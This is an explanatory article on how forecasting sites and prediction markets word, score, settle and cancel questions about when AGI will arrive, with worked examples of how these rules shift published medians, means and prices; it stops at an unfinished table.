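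Her median depends on how the platform converts her old forecast. If it moves the 3 points into "later than", her median stays in the middle of 2033. If it drops them and scales up the rest, her median becomes February 2033, four or five months earlier. If it withdraws her forecast and asks for a new one, the published median excludes her until she submits it.

We can't tell from the listings which of these happened. Between the end of October 2025 and June 2026, the median moved from June 2033 to February 2033, and the upper quartile fell by four years, from June 2045 to June 2041. The lower quartile moved later by five months. Eight months of AI news could have caused all these changes even if the range had no effect. The median fell much more between June and December 2026, but the close date had already changed by then, so that change can't easily explain the fall.

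The close date also affects how many points a forecaster can earn. Metaculus averages scores over the period from a question's opening to its scheduled close date, and if the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. Question 5121 opened in August 2020. If AGI arrived in April 2030, the question would have been open for 9.6 years, which is 5% of the 179 years to the old close date of December 2199 but 16% of the 59 years to the new one, January 2080. A forecaster whose curve was worth 100 points for as long as the question was open would finish with 5 points under the old date and 16 under the new one.

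Moving the close date from 2199 to 2080 may also make old forecasts expire sooner. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast if the forecaster hasn't updated or confirmed it for 10% of the question's lifetime. That is almost 18 years with the 2199 close date and just under 6 with the 2080 one. If Metaculus uses the new date for this calculation, the published median will depend more on people who have looked at the question recently.

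### Manifold's "AGI When?"

Traders in Manifold's *AGI When?* market bet on individual years. The market resolves to the year in which an AI system can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. Manifold uses the market for the large clock on its AI page.

The last answer in the Manifold market is 2049, and early in 2025 traders began asking whether it also covered later years. Reeves had been betting heavily on "after 2025" and worried that he would lose everything if the answer was 2051 or later. Another trader replied that the last year in such markets normally includes everything after it, and thought it would be wrong to undo 25 years of profits just because AGI hadn't arrived. Others said the point had already been settled. As one remembered the rule, the market resolves to 2049 if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2048.

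A share in 2049, the market's last listed year, pays out if AGI arrives that year, arrives later, or never arrives. Anyone who reads the share's price as the probability that AGI arrives in 2049 will overestimate that probability. The rule is in the market's comments but not in its description.

The headline figure has a different problem because it is a mean, which can be later than the median. In April 2025 it read "2031 expected". When it was again at 2031, a trader added up the prices for 2025 to 2029, got 62%, and pointed out that the median must therefore be 2029 or earlier. Another user explained that the headline is the sum of each year multiplied by its probability, with 2049 standing for everything at the end.

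Both figures can be right. If the 62% averages 2027, the other 38% needs to average only about 2037 or 2038 to bring the mean to 2031. According to its description, the market is meant to find the Manifold community's median prediction, so a mean is an odd choice for the headline. A related market suggests the same gap. In April 2025, traders gave a 58% chance that AI would pass the test in the Kapor–Kurzweil bet by the end of 2029, while the clock showed 2031.

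By May 2026, the headline date on Manifold had jumped to 2046, and neither the description nor the comments explain why. If the headline was still a mean with the last answer counted as 2049, traders had put at most 15% on the years up to 2029, down from 62%, because each percentage point there pulls the mean at least 0.2 years below 2049. The prices of the separate years are a better check than the headline on whether traders really believed this.

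A figure like 2046 is also easy to misread. Omar thinks there is only a 22% chance of AGI by the end of 2049. If he alone set the prices in this market, he would put 78% on the last answer, which covers later years and never, and the headline date would be 2046. Under this rule, even someone certain that AGI would never arrive would produce a headline date of 2049, which is within most readers' lifetimes.

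### How the last answer moves the mean

Ruth has 25% left over after 2049, of which 10% is for AGI never arriving. To get a mean from a list of years, someone has to choose a year to stand for that 25%. If it is 2049, and we count from the start of 2027 and use the midpoint of each stretch as before, her mean is

(10 × 0.5 + 30 × 2.5 + 20 × 6.5 + 15 × 16 + 25 × 22.5) / 100 ≈ 10.1 years

which is early in 2037. If the year is 2100, the 22.5 becomes 73.5, and the mean is 22.9 years, or late 2049. The list could also stop sooner. If the last answer were "2035 or later" and the site counted it as 2035, her mean would be the middle of 2032.

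| Ruth's later probability | Year that stands for it | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% after 2035, or never | 2035 | mid-2032 | mid-2033 |
| 25% after 2049, or never | 2049 | early 2037 | mid-2033 |
| 25% after 2049, or never | 2100 | late 2049 | mid-2033 |

All three means come from the same belief, but they are up to 17 years apart. Changing the year that stands for the last answer moves the mean by the size of that change times the probability on that answer. For Ruth, going from 2049 to 2100 moves the mean by 25% × 51 ≈ 13 years.

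In the top row, the mean is a year earlier than the median. A long tail normally pulls the mean later, but this list cuts the tail off too early for that. A mean from a short list therefore isn't reliably biased towards later dates.

Her median stays at 2033 however the list treats the years after 2035, because her cumulative probability reaches 50% that year. This holds only if the median falls within the list's range. If the list ended in 2030, it could show only that her median was later than 2030, and Omar's median would be later than the last year of every list in the table. When a median falls after the last year, a site that publishes it should write "later than 2049", for example, rather than give the last year as the median.

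### Exact years and "by" years

Reeves's market on Manifold also has an answer for each year, but it defines AGI as having arrived, roughly, when anyone hiring a remote worker would prefer an AI based only on the quality of the work. In October 2025, the definition was still unfinished and Reeves was asking people not to trade yet, so the market's prices from that time are weak evidence about AGI.

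The market shows how easily people misread a list of years. One trader asked how the answer for 2026 would resolve if AGI arrived in 2025. Manifold's rules now specify that only the exact year counts, so the 2028 answer would not also resolve Yes if AGI came in 2027. Reeves also edited the title because he was afraid people would assume the answers were cumulative and bid the last one, "2035+", far too high.

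Here is how Ruth would price such a list, next to her answers to "by the end of year X".

| Answer | AGI arrives in exactly this year | AGI arrives by the end of this year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 10% | 40% |
| 2034 | 4% | 56% |
| 2035 | 4% | 60% |

If the list ended with "2035+", she would give that answer 44%: 4% for 2035, 30% for a later arrival and 10% for never. (This assumes that the market pays out on "2035+" if AGI never comes, rather than cancelling the bets.) A trader with the same beliefs who thought "2035+" also covered AGI arriving before 2035, but not AGI never arriving, would price it at 90%, which is the mistake Reeves was worried about.

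The 44% for the last answer is also higher than the probability of any single year, but only because the last answer covers so much time. Ruth still thinks AGI is more likely than not to arrive before 2035, so a headline that reported her most likely answer would make her look more sceptical than she is.

Metaculus has separate formats for lists of exact years and lists of deadlines. In a multiple-choice question, exactly one option can be right, the probabilities add up to 100%, and each forecaster gets one score. That suits exact years, as long as there is an option for everything after the last one. For deadlines such as "by 2025", "by 2026" and "by 2027", Metaculus recommends a question group, which puts several independent yes-or-no questions on one page. More than one can resolve Yes, and each gets its own score. If AGI arrives in 2029, only the 2029 option is right on an exact-year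 list, but in a question group the questions for 2029 and every later deadline all resolve Yes.

The site calculates the community's probability for each question in a group separately, so the probabilities can be inconsistent. For example, it can publish a higher probability for "by 2029" than for "by 2030" if different people have answered the two questions. In a real-money market, traders could profit from the mistake, but on a forecasting site somebody has to notice it and update their forecast.

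The two kinds of answer can also move in opposite directions as time passes. Suppose 2027 ends without AGI and Ruth has learned nothing else. Her probability of AGI by the end of 2035 falls from 60% to 56%, but her probability that it arrives in 2035 itself rises from 4% to 4.4%, because she now spreads the 10% she had given to 2027 across the remaining outcomes. If there is still no AGI by the end of 2030, the two probabilities are 33% and 6.7%.

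## Questions left open after their deadline

A question can stay unresolved for days or months after its deadline because somebody still has to review the evidence and declare an answer. The wait is usually short, but it gets longer when people disagree about what happened, as they probably will over a claim of AGI.

### Closed but not resolved

Traders in a closed Manifold market must hold their positions until the creator resolves or reopens it. Extending the close date, as Manifold advises, lets them trade again but doesn't change the deadline in the question's wording. A market on AGI "before 2026" that reopens in February 2026 still depends only on whether AGI arrived by the end of 2025.

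Some question creators plan for a gap between the deadline and the resolution. One Manifold market asked whether language models would outdo ordinary office workers at every computer task before 2026, to test a prediction by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Its creator promised to judge the question in January 2026, after asking people for tasks that the models still failed. Nothing AI companies released after the deadline could change the answer, and the creator resolved the market No on 17 January.

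Kalshi settles most markets within about three hours of the outcome becoming known, but it sometimes waits longer for official data, and some contracts set a later time for determining the result. On Metaculus, listed resolution dates are often approximate, so a question that remains unresolved after its date is not evidence about AGI.

### How Polymarket settles a market

At Kalshi, a staff member decides whether an event meets the criteria, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday*. Polymarket relies on UMA, a blockchain system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on disputed answers. Polymarket's *Resolution* describes the steps.

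1. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by putting up an equal bond. If nobody does, the market resolves as proposed, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. After a challenge, someone makes a second proposal, which can also face a challenge. The market ignores the first one, so that a single careless proposer or challenger can't force a vote.
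4. If someone challenges the second proposal, both sides have 24 to 48 hours to present evidence in UMA's online chat. Token holders then vote for about 48 hours.

A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve. After a vote, the losing side forfeits its bond and the winner receives half of it. A challenger therefore stands to gain $375 or lose $750, so the bond alone makes a challenge worthwhile only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning.

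Someone with a large position needs much less confidence to challenge a proposed answer. Suppose a trader holds 10,000 Yes shares and someone proposes No. The shares are worth nothing if the proposal stands, but they pay $10,000 if the trader challenges it and the voters choose Yes. A 7% chance of winning the vote justifies risking $750 on a challenge, so a contract with a lot of money on it will probably attract one whenever the answer is at all arguable.

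Since September 2025, Polymarket has been able to limit who proposes resolutions, market by market, to people on an approved list, though its documentation still describes proposing as open to anyone. Qualifying requires at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*. Anyone can still challenge a proposal. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month.

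Risk Labs, which develops UMA, also runs an automated review of proposals and can extend the challenge period for a flagged one past the two hours, with no fixed limit. A proposal stating that a company has announced AGI would be an obvious candidate for an extension.

Token holders can give four answers.

| Answer | When it applies | What traders receive |
|---|---|---|
| No | The event did not happen by the deadline | $1 for each No share |
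| Yes | The event happened by the deadline | $1 for each Yes share |
| Unknown | The deadline has passed and neither answer fits | 50 cents for every share |
| Too early | Someone proposed an answer before the result was settled | Nothing yet, and the market stays open |

Whether a proposal is "too early" depends on when it was made, and a proposer who acts too early loses the bond even if the answer later proves correct. UMA (2025) gives the example of a football team that is 100 points ahead with ten seconds left, when it is still too early to propose the winner. Likewise, if someone proposed No on Polymarket's OpenAI contract on 30 December, voters should answer "too early", however unlikely an announcement on New Year's Eve was.

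UMA's *Polymarket*, the guide for people who check proposals, says voters should never answer "unknown" before the deadline or "too early" after it.

### A "too early" vote after the deadline

In July 2025 voters crossed that line. Thailand and Cambodia were fighting, and Thailand had confirmed airstrikes on the morning of 24 July. That afternoon Polymarket opened a market on whether Thailand would strike Cambodia by the end of 25 July, New York time. Polymarket Guide's *Did Thailand strike Cambodia?* explains that a Yes required a drone, missile or air strike after the market opened, confirmed by either the Thai government or a consensus of credible reporting.

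The evidence was mixed. A Cambodian general said that Thailand had struck again, while the Thai government denied hitting the Preah Vihear temple. According to the timeline in Polymarket Guide's *What Happened?*, Reuters reported Thai strikes from the ground and *The Wall Street Journal* cited the general's statement. The price of a Yes share rose to about 65 cents on the first reports but had fallen back to about 10 cents several hours before the deadline.

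Proposals and challenges followed, and Polymarket issued a vague clarification. The token holders then voted "too early", although the deadline had passed. In similar earlier cases, they had usually voted No and occasionally "unknown", according to Polymarket Guide's *Evolving Use of P4*.

A participant called JessicaOnlyChild argued that the proposal might be wrong but could not be too early, and that voters should ignore evidence from after it was made, since otherwise the deadline would mean little. Lee, from Risk Labs, thought "too early" was a reasonable answer while the facts remained ambiguous. The Guide doubts that they were ambiguous enough, since the price rose to 35 cents twice during the dispute and fell back to 10 cents each time. But by then traders were forecasting the vote as well as the strike, so the price is weak evidence about either.

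JessicaOnlyChild was right under UMA's written guidance. The older practice also has a drawback, because a No is final even if solid confirmation arrives the next day. One suggestion was to give ambiguous markets a fixed extension with a final deadline. Polymarket instead added a looser clause to later contracts. The contract for strikes by 30 June 2026, as reproduced in Orrery's *Thailand strikes Cambodia by June 30, 2026?*, "may remain open after resolution time for confirming evidence" if there is ambiguity, and the clause doesn't limit how long.

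Suppose an OpenAI executive makes a remark on 30 December 2026 about having reached AGI, and someone proposes No on 1 January. Voters who followed the written guidance would have to choose between No, Yes and "unknown". If they followed the Thailand precedent, they could answer "too early" and leave the market open well into 2027.

Leaving a question open after its deadline helps when facts are missing, because a reporter may later confirm that a missile landed or that a leaked announcement is authentic. But when Greg Brockman said in September that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, people could disagree only about whether his remark amounted to an announcement, not about whether he had made it. If such a remark came in December and OpenAI clarified it in January, traders would argue over whether OpenAI had confirmed a December announcement or made a new one after the deadline.

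Polymarket's traders have already had an argument of this sort. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that they bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform before the end of 2025. In November the company let in a small group of testers. Traders disagreed about whether that made the platform "live", and the question went to a vote.

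The possibility of an "unknown" answer would also affect how to read an AGI price. If a trader gives a 6% chance to Yes and a 4% chance to a 50-50 split, a Yes share is worth 6 + 4 × 0.5 = 8 cents. Reading that price as an 8% chance of an announcement would overstate the trader's 6% estimate by a third.

### Manifold's yearly AGI markets

On Manifold, the user RemNi created a series of markets asking whether AGI would arrive before 2025, before 2026 and so on, up to 2048. The markets share one description, which requires a system that can, among other things, reason, plan, "learn quickly, and learn from experience". RemNi had not found a more precise definition that seemed right, and planned to stay close to the general consensus.

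After RemNi deleted the account, Daniel Reeves, who runs a competing AGI market, raised the problem in about March 2025. He asked traders on Manifold whether the series should copy *AGI When?*, the market based on a demanding Turing test. He disclosed that he was betting heavily on No.

Many of them disliked the idea of resolving the question with a test of deception. One argued that judges who knew the weaknesses of current systems would catch out a real AGI with trick questions that many humans would also fail. Another expected the leading laboratories to train their models not to deceive people, so the question would resolve a year or two late. Reeves thought a system that wasn't truly AGI was unlikely to pass such a test.

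The main alternative was the "drop-in remote worker" standard from Reeves's own market. A trader called Dulaman thought this was too weak, because a system might do a programmer's job without learning quickly from experience. Another trader wanted to keep the original description, but Reeves pointed out that nobody was left to explain what its phrases meant. Reeves and at least one other trader also wanted to avoid cancelling the markets, which would take back profits people had made years before.

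A moderator called Stralor decided on 2 November 2025 that the series would follow Reeves's market on the specific year of AGI, according to the note on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* If Reeves's market resolves No for a given year and every earlier one, the corresponding market in the series also resolves No. If it resolves Yes, the moderators will examine the details before deciding.

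Under the rule, a No resolution is nearly automatic, but a Yes can still be disputed. For example, someone who sees a 20% chance that AGI will be recognised in Reeves's market by the end of 2027, and a 75% chance that the moderators will then agree, would give the "before 2028" market a 15% chance of resolving Yes.

The "before 2026" market stood at about 1% in a copy made before its deadline. It can't have resolved Yes, because a system that qualified before 2026 would also have qualified before 2027, and the "before 2027" market was still open at 3% in May 2026. Under Stralor's rule, the "before 2026" market should have resolved No once Reeves's market had ruled out 2025.

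In the same month, traders on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* gave it a 15% chance. Manifold's price for "before 2029" had been 29% in April. In June, Kalshi's traders gave a 64% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2029. Much of the gap between the two 2029 figures probably arises because Kalshi's market depends on a company's announcement, while Manifold's depends on a moderator's judgement. One commenter suggested that prices in the Manifold series had fallen after traders realised that RemNi was gone and that the moderators would be more conservative.

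Reeves's market is an unreliable basis for so many others because its definition was still unfinished in October 2025. Reeves also trades in it, though he has promised to hand the final decision to someone else if necessary. The market's list of years ends at "2035+", while RemNi's series goes on to 2048. Unless someone adds more years, it will resolve the same way whether AGI arrives in 2036 or 2046.

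### What moderators do with abandoned markets

RemNi's series needed a special rule, but Manifold also has general instructions for moderators on markets whose creators have disappeared. A creator counts as inactive after two weeks without a bet, a comment or a new market. If the answer is obvious, a moderator can resolve an inactive creator's market immediately, while an active creator first gets a message and a day to respond.

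If the close date has passed and the answer isn't clear, the moderator can reopen the market. The hardest cases are those where something has happened that might meet the criteria, depending on how one reads them. Moderators should then try to reach the creator, and can wait a couple of months if the alternative is to cancel the market, which is the last resort. If that fails, three moderators can resolve the market, but only if all three agree that the evidence clearly favours one reading.

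Three moderators would struggle to reach a unanimous decision if a company had claimed AGI that year and half the field had dismissed the claim. A single dissenter could then push the market towards cancellation. The moderators would easily agree on No if nobody had made a serious claim.

### Markets with no deadline

A few markets have no deadline. In Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?*, the creator planned to run a poll at the start of each year asking whether there had been AGI in the previous year. The market stays open until more than half of the respondents say yes, then pays out on the year that poll asked about. The creator wanted people in the future to decide what AGI means.

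The method depends on someone continuing to run the polls. The creator was on a break when the poll about 2024 was due, so another user made one. Manifold also lists a close date in 2050, which somebody will have to extend if respondents are still saying no. The market has only six traders, so its prices aren't very informative.

Nobody can win this market by betting that AGI will never arrive, because in that case it never resolves. The prices for all possible years should add up to 100%, but Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI never comes, so her probabilities for those years add up to only 90%. If she assumes that the poll would recognise AGI in the year it arrived, her 40% for the years to 2030 becomes 44%, as it did when she assumed that AGI would arrive at some point. A market without a deadline therefore pushes traders towards probabilities that are conditional on AGI arriving.

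RemNi also set up markets on whether AGI would arrive before other events. In the spring of 2025, traders on Manifold gave AGI a 33% chance of arriving before a human next walked on the Moon, and an 83% chance of arriving before room-temperature superconductors. These prices reflect which event traders expect first, not when they expect it. News of a delayed Moon landing would raise the first price even if nobody had changed their mind about AGI. If neither event ever happens, the market has nothing to resolve on.

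### The cost of waiting

Traders who buy shares in a question that resolves years from now can't use the money for anything else until they sell or the question resolves. Suppose Ruth can earn 5% a year elsewhere and is considering a four-year contract on whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. A dollar paid in four years is worth $1/1.05⁴, or about 82 cents, today. She thinks Yes is 40% likely, so a Yes share is worth 40% × 82 ≈ 33 cents to her, and a No share is worth 60% × 82 ≈ 49 cents.

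She therefore gains by buying Yes only below about 33 cents, and by buying No only below 49 cents, when Yes is above about 51. Between those two Yes prices, she does better to keep her money. Yes could trade at 35 cents or at 50 cents even if everyone in the market agreed with her.

Written generally, for a belief p, an interest rate r and a wait of T years:

d = 1/(1 + r)^T

Buy Yes below p × d

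Buy No when Yes is above 1 − (1 − p) × d

The gap between the two limits is 1 − d, or about 18 cents here, whatever the trader believes. The calculation assumes that both shares pay at the end of the four years. A No share can't pay before the deadline, but a Yes share can if AGI arrives early. If Ruth's probability is spread evenly over the period, her limit for Yes rises from 33 to about 36 cents.

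The effect is largest for traders who are nearly certain of No. A trader who gives AGI a 3% chance by the end of 2030 would buy No only if Yes cost more than about 20 cents. The price of an unlikely outcome with a distant deadline can therefore stay far too high, because nobody can profit by correcting it. One month before the deadline, the same trader would buy No if Yes cost more than 3.4 cents.

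Platforms can shrink the gap by paying traders while they wait. Kalshi pays eligible users in the United States 3.5% a year on cash and open positions if their average monthly balance is at least $250. It values open positions at the last traded price. Polymarket pays 4% a year in selected markets. At launch, blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* named markets about politics and geopolitics, such as the 2028 presidential election. Both companies can change their rates at any time.

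The table shows roughly how these payments would change Ruth's limits if the rates lasted four years and the shares traded near her own valuation.

| Interest on her position | Buys Yes below | Buys No when Yes is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 cents | 51 cents |
| 3.5% (Kalshi) | 38 cents | 43 cents |
| 4% (Polymarket, eligible markets only) | 38 cents | 42 cents |
| 5% | 40 cents | 40 cents |

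Manifold's play money earns no interest, but traders who tie it up miss other bets, so the site offers loans to make up for this. Users can claim a free loan every day worth 1% to 3% of the value of their positions, up to what they paid for each position and up to 5% of their equity in any one market. At the 1% rate, someone with 10,000 mana in equity and 400 in an AGI market could borrow back the whole 400 in a little over three months and bet it elsewhere. Paying members can borrow more at 0.03% interest a day, or about 11% a year, so these larger loans suit a trader with a good short-term bet better than one waiting for 2048.

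Under the moderators' instructions, a wait of a couple of months is acceptable because of the free loans. The loans don't remove the risk, since Manifold deducts them when the market resolves, and a trader who has lost both bets can end up with a negative balance.

Delays in resolution also affect prices after the deadline. A No share bought for 98 cents the day after the deadline earns 2 cents. That is an excellent return if the market resolves within a week, but less than the money would earn at 5% annual interest if a dispute keeps the market open for more than about five months. A Yes price of 2 cents after the deadline may therefore reflect only traders' doubts about when they will be paid.

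## Cancelled questions: N/A, annulled and ambiguous

A platform that can't settle a question fairly may cancel it. Forecasters then get no score, or traders get their stakes back. If forecasters expect the platform to cancel mainly when AGI has not arrived, they do best by forecasting a higher probability of AGI than they believe.

### Ambiguous and annulled questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has two ways to cancel a question, and it doesn't score forecasts in either case. Administrators resolve a question as ambiguous if they can't establish what happened, because reports conflict or the information isn't available. They annul it if, in the site's words, "reality is clear but the question is not". Until the site introduced annulment in April 2023, it used "ambiguous" for both situations.

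An AGI question could resolve as ambiguous or be annulled. If a laboratory said it had a qualifying system, showed it to a few outsiders who disagreed about it, and then shut it down, nobody else could check the claim, so "ambiguous" would fit. If the criteria required a certain score on a benchmark, and its owners rewrote the test so that new scores meant something different, Metaculus might annul the question. The system's score would be known, but the question was written on the assumption that the test would stay the same.

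A question about the first time something happens can also open after it has already happened. One Metaculus question asked whether, before 2026, Facebook would add a feature to explain its news feed recommendations. Facebook had done so before the question opened, but the question's author hadn't known this, and the question resolved as ambiguous. An AGI question could end the same way if people came to agree that AGI already existed when the question opened. Kalshi's any-company contract avoids this problem by counting only announcements made after the market opened.

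Metaculus tries to avoid cancelling questions. If a source disappears, administrators look for an equivalent, and for the most important questions the site can name a person or group to decide the outcome. Barnett's three-person committee has a similar role for question 5121. Even so, about 8% of Metaculus questions have been annulled, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026).

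Resolvers also differ in how readily they cancel questions. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents write and resolve 1,499 questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which did most of the resolving, would not have annulled any. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which stepped in when the Gemini agents disagreed, annulled five. A human expert who checked 100 of the questions thought three should have been annulled because the data needed to resolve them was unavailable, and the agents had caught only one of those.

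### Refunds on Manifold and half-payments on Polymarket

When Manifold resolves a market as N/A, it reverses every trade. Traders get back what they staked, and anyone who sold shares at a profit loses that profit. If Ruth bought 100 Yes shares for 30 mana and sold them a year later for 60, an N/A resolution would take 30 mana from her balance. If she had already spent her profit, her balance could go negative.

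Manifold lets only moderators and staff resolve a market as N/A, and it tells creators not to set up markets that rely on N/A resolution. Moderators treat it as a last resort, for example when they can't agree on what an abandoned market's criteria mean.

When neither answer fits, Polymarket pays 50 cents a share, regardless of what the trader paid. Someone who bought Yes on an AGI contract at 8 cents would make 42 cents a share, and someone who bought No at 92 cents would lose 42. Under Manifold's rule, both would get their money back.

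### How cancellation changes the best forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks a question will resolve Yes with probability P(Yes) and No with probability P(No), and that otherwise the platform will cancel it. If she states q, her expected Brier penalty is

P(Yes) × (1 − q)² + P(No) × q² + P(cancelled) × 0

The last term is zero whatever she states, so she can ignore it. The penalty is lowest when q equals P(Yes) divided by P(Yes) + P(No). Those two probabilities add up to everything except cancellation, which gives

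best forecast = P(Yes) / (1 − P(cancelled))

If cancelled questions aren't scored, forecasters maximize their expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule by reporting the probability of a Yes given that the platform doesn't cancel the question. A market that refunds stakes rewards the same estimate. A Yes share bought at price q gains 1 − q on a Yes, loses q on a No and refunds q if the market is void, so a trader breaks even on average when q equals that conditional probability.

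Ruth gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If the question has a 20% chance of being cancelled whether or not AGI arrives, her probability of a Yes resolution falls to 32%, but her best forecast is still 40% (32/80). If the platform instead cancels the question in half of the cases where AGI doesn't arrive, the chance of cancellation is 30% and her best forecast rises to 57% (40/70). The table compares her with Omar, who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the same date.

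| Rule | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI always resolves No | 40% | 10% |
| 20% chance of cancellation, with or without AGI | 40% | 10% |
| Half of the outcomes without AGI cancelled | 57% | 18% |
| All of the outcomes without AGI cancelled | 100% | 100% |
| Half of the outcomes with AGI cancelled | 25% | 5% |
| Half of the outcomes without AGI pay 50-50 | 55% | 32.5% |

Cancelling half of the outcomes without AGI doubles the odds of a Yes. Ruth's odds rise from 40:60 to 40:30, and Omar's rise from 10:90 to 10:45. A 50-50 payout instead adds half the probability of that payout to the price. The two rules happen to give similar figures for Ruth, but the 50-50 rule more than triples Omar's price because he gives so much probability to AGI not arriving.

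Kalshi settles some markets at a last fair price, which could distort forecasts much less. If 2030 ended without AGI, the price of a Yes share would already be close to zero, so settling at that price would pay traders about the same as a No resolution. Ruth would still value the share at 40 cents today.

An 8% annulment rate has a limited effect on Ruth's forecast. If all the annulments came from outcomes without AGI, her best forecast would be 40/92, or 43%. If they all came from outcomes with AGI, her best forecast would be 32/92, or 35%. The rate for AGI questions could be well above 8%, though, since people disagree so much about the definition of AGI.

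If the platform cancels the question whenever AGI has not arrived by the deadline, Ruth and Omar both forecast 100%, and readers learn nothing about what either believes. Metaculus warns against questions that have no clear way to resolve No, so that the only realistic results are Yes and annulment. One example would be a question on whether any laboratory secretly had AGI at the end of 2030. A leak could resolve it Yes, but the absence of a leak wouldn't show that no laboratory had AGI. The question's author could fix this by adding that it resolves No if no evidence has come out by, say, the end of 2032.

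Ordinary deadline questions about AGI avoid cancellation because they resolve No by default. Metaculus accepts questions that require strong evidence for a Yes, as long as both answers are possible.

### A year market that is void without AGI

Cancellation can also change a median. Suppose a market has a separate price for each year up to 2049 and refunds everyone if AGI has not arrived by then. Ruth thinks there is a 75% chance that it will have arrived, so she divides each of her probabilities by 0.75. Her 40% probability of AGI by the end of 2030 becomes 53%. Her median becomes the date when F(t) reaches 37.5%, half of 75%. F(t) rises 10 points a year from 10% at the end of 2027 to 40% at the end of 2030, so it reaches 37.5% around the end of September 2030.

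Omar puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2049 at only about 22%, so the rule affects his figures far more.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2030, as believed | 40% | 10% |
| AGI by the end of 2030, in the void market | 53% | 46% |
| Median, as believed | mid-2033 | later than 2079 |
| Median in the void market | September 2030 | spring 2032 |

Ruth gives AGI by the end of 2030 four times the probability that Omar does, but in this market they would publish nearly the same forecast. Omar's median would be in 2032, even though he thinks there is a 78% chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2050. Asking experts in a survey to assume that AGI arrives this century changes their answers in the same way.

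The rule also affects the mean of Ruth's forecast. In Manifold's *AGI When?*, any arrival after 2049, or no arrival at all, is counted as 2049, which puts her mean in early 2037. If the market were void in those cases, her mean would be at the end of 2032.

A reader can recover Ruth's original 40% by multiplying the 53% by her 75% chance that the market isn't void, but most markets don't publish that second number. Under one proposal, Manifold would sell N/A shares that pay out if the market is void, and their price would reflect traders' estimate of that chance. If a market showed 57% for Yes and N/A traded at 30%, the implied chance of a Yes resolution would be 40%. One drawback, according to the proposal's description, is that people holding N/A shares would have a reason to push for cancellation. Traders gave the idea a 7% chance of adoption by the end of 2025.

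### Reeves's case against N/A

Daniel Reeves makes the main argument against cancelling markets in Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* He thinks working out how a flawed question should resolve is usually worth the effort. His lesser complaints are that N/A wipes out people's work and surprises those who had already taken their profits. Traders who expect N/A also have less reason to make the price accurate.

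His more serious worry is cheating. The creator of a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas could bet everything on Yes. If aliens arrive, the creator wins. If they don't, he starts an argument about what "aliens" meant and suggests that a refund would be fairest. If he cancels the market whenever he would lose, a Yes share is a good bet for him at any price below a dollar. This would be easier in a market on AGI, because people already disagree about what the term means. Joshua Wilkes, a trader, pointed out that ordinary traders can try something similar by spotting an ambiguity, betting on the reading that pays more, and demanding N/A if the creator rules the other way.

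Reeves's other example is a market that helps someone make a decision. A person asks whether they will be happy with a virtual-reality headset and promises to refund all traders if they don't buy it. A trader who thinks there is only a 10% chance can't profit from betting on that belief. If the trader pushes the price down to 10%, the person doesn't buy the headset and the trader gets a refund. If the person buys it anyway and likes it, the trader loses. So the price stays too high. The same would happen if an AI company asked traders whether a new model would be safe to release, and cancelled the market if it decided against the release.

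Several people defended N/A in their replies. Sailfish said that conditional markets need it. Eliza sometimes announces in advance that a market will resolve N/A if an unlikely event that has little to do with the question happens. Without that rule, traders would also have to estimate the event's probability, and very unlikely events are hard to price on Manifold. Reeves agreed that this is fine as long as the event doesn't bias the price.

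A commenter called travis compared N/A to the refund bookmakers usually give on a horse that doesn't run. Bettors want to know which horse is fastest, so they prefer a price that assumes the horse runs. He also described a Manifold market on the 2024 American presidential election. Traders could pick only one winner, and nobody could add Kamala Harris after Joe Biden dropped out. The moderators decided to cancel the market if she won and changed the title to match. If Trump and Harris had each had about a 49% chance, the rule would have pushed Trump's price to about 49/51, or 96%, because bets would have counted only if Harris lost.

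Reeves concluded that, as a general principle, the chance of N/A should be the same however the event turns out. The formula supports this, because cancellation then doesn't change the forecast. People who write conditional questions break this principle on purpose, because they want the changed forecast. The 96% was a good answer to "Will Trump win if Harris doesn't?" but a terrible answer to "Will Trump win?"

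Reeves prefers to resolve ambiguous results to a percentage. If an event three-quarters happened, the market can resolve at 75%, and each Yes share pays 75% of its full value. In a later discussion on Manifold, he suggested using this for markets that depend on the judgement of a creator who has disappeared. Moderators would estimate the probability that the creator would have said Yes, perhaps starting from the market price before anyone knew the creator had gone. Eliza replied that the price would not be a guide if traders had anticipated this.

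### When AGI is "genuinely ambiguous"

Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* has ten traders and resolves N/A, with refunds, if AGI is "genuinely ambiguous" at the deadline, the start of 2030. This condition is much harder to apply than a rule such as "void if the horse doesn't run".

The question resolves Yes only if a single publicly demonstrated system performs at expert level in at least five fields, learns new tasks from minimal instruction, and does valuable work over several days without help. Credible researchers or major laboratories must also widely recognise the system as AGI, unless it meets OpenAI's standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A company's own marketing is not enough for the question to resolve Yes.

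These criteria leave a lot of room for dispute, because researchers could easily disagree over whether a system is AGI and there is no agreed way to measure "most economically valuable work". The rules don't specify how much disagreement makes the result ambiguous, and they don't stop the creator from betting. The creator can't cancel the market alone, since Manifold reserves N/A for moderators and staff.

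The rule could raise or lower the price, depending on which cases end in dispute. Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. Here is what she would forecast under different assumptions about the disputes.

| What people dispute | Clear Yes | Ambiguous | Clear No | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
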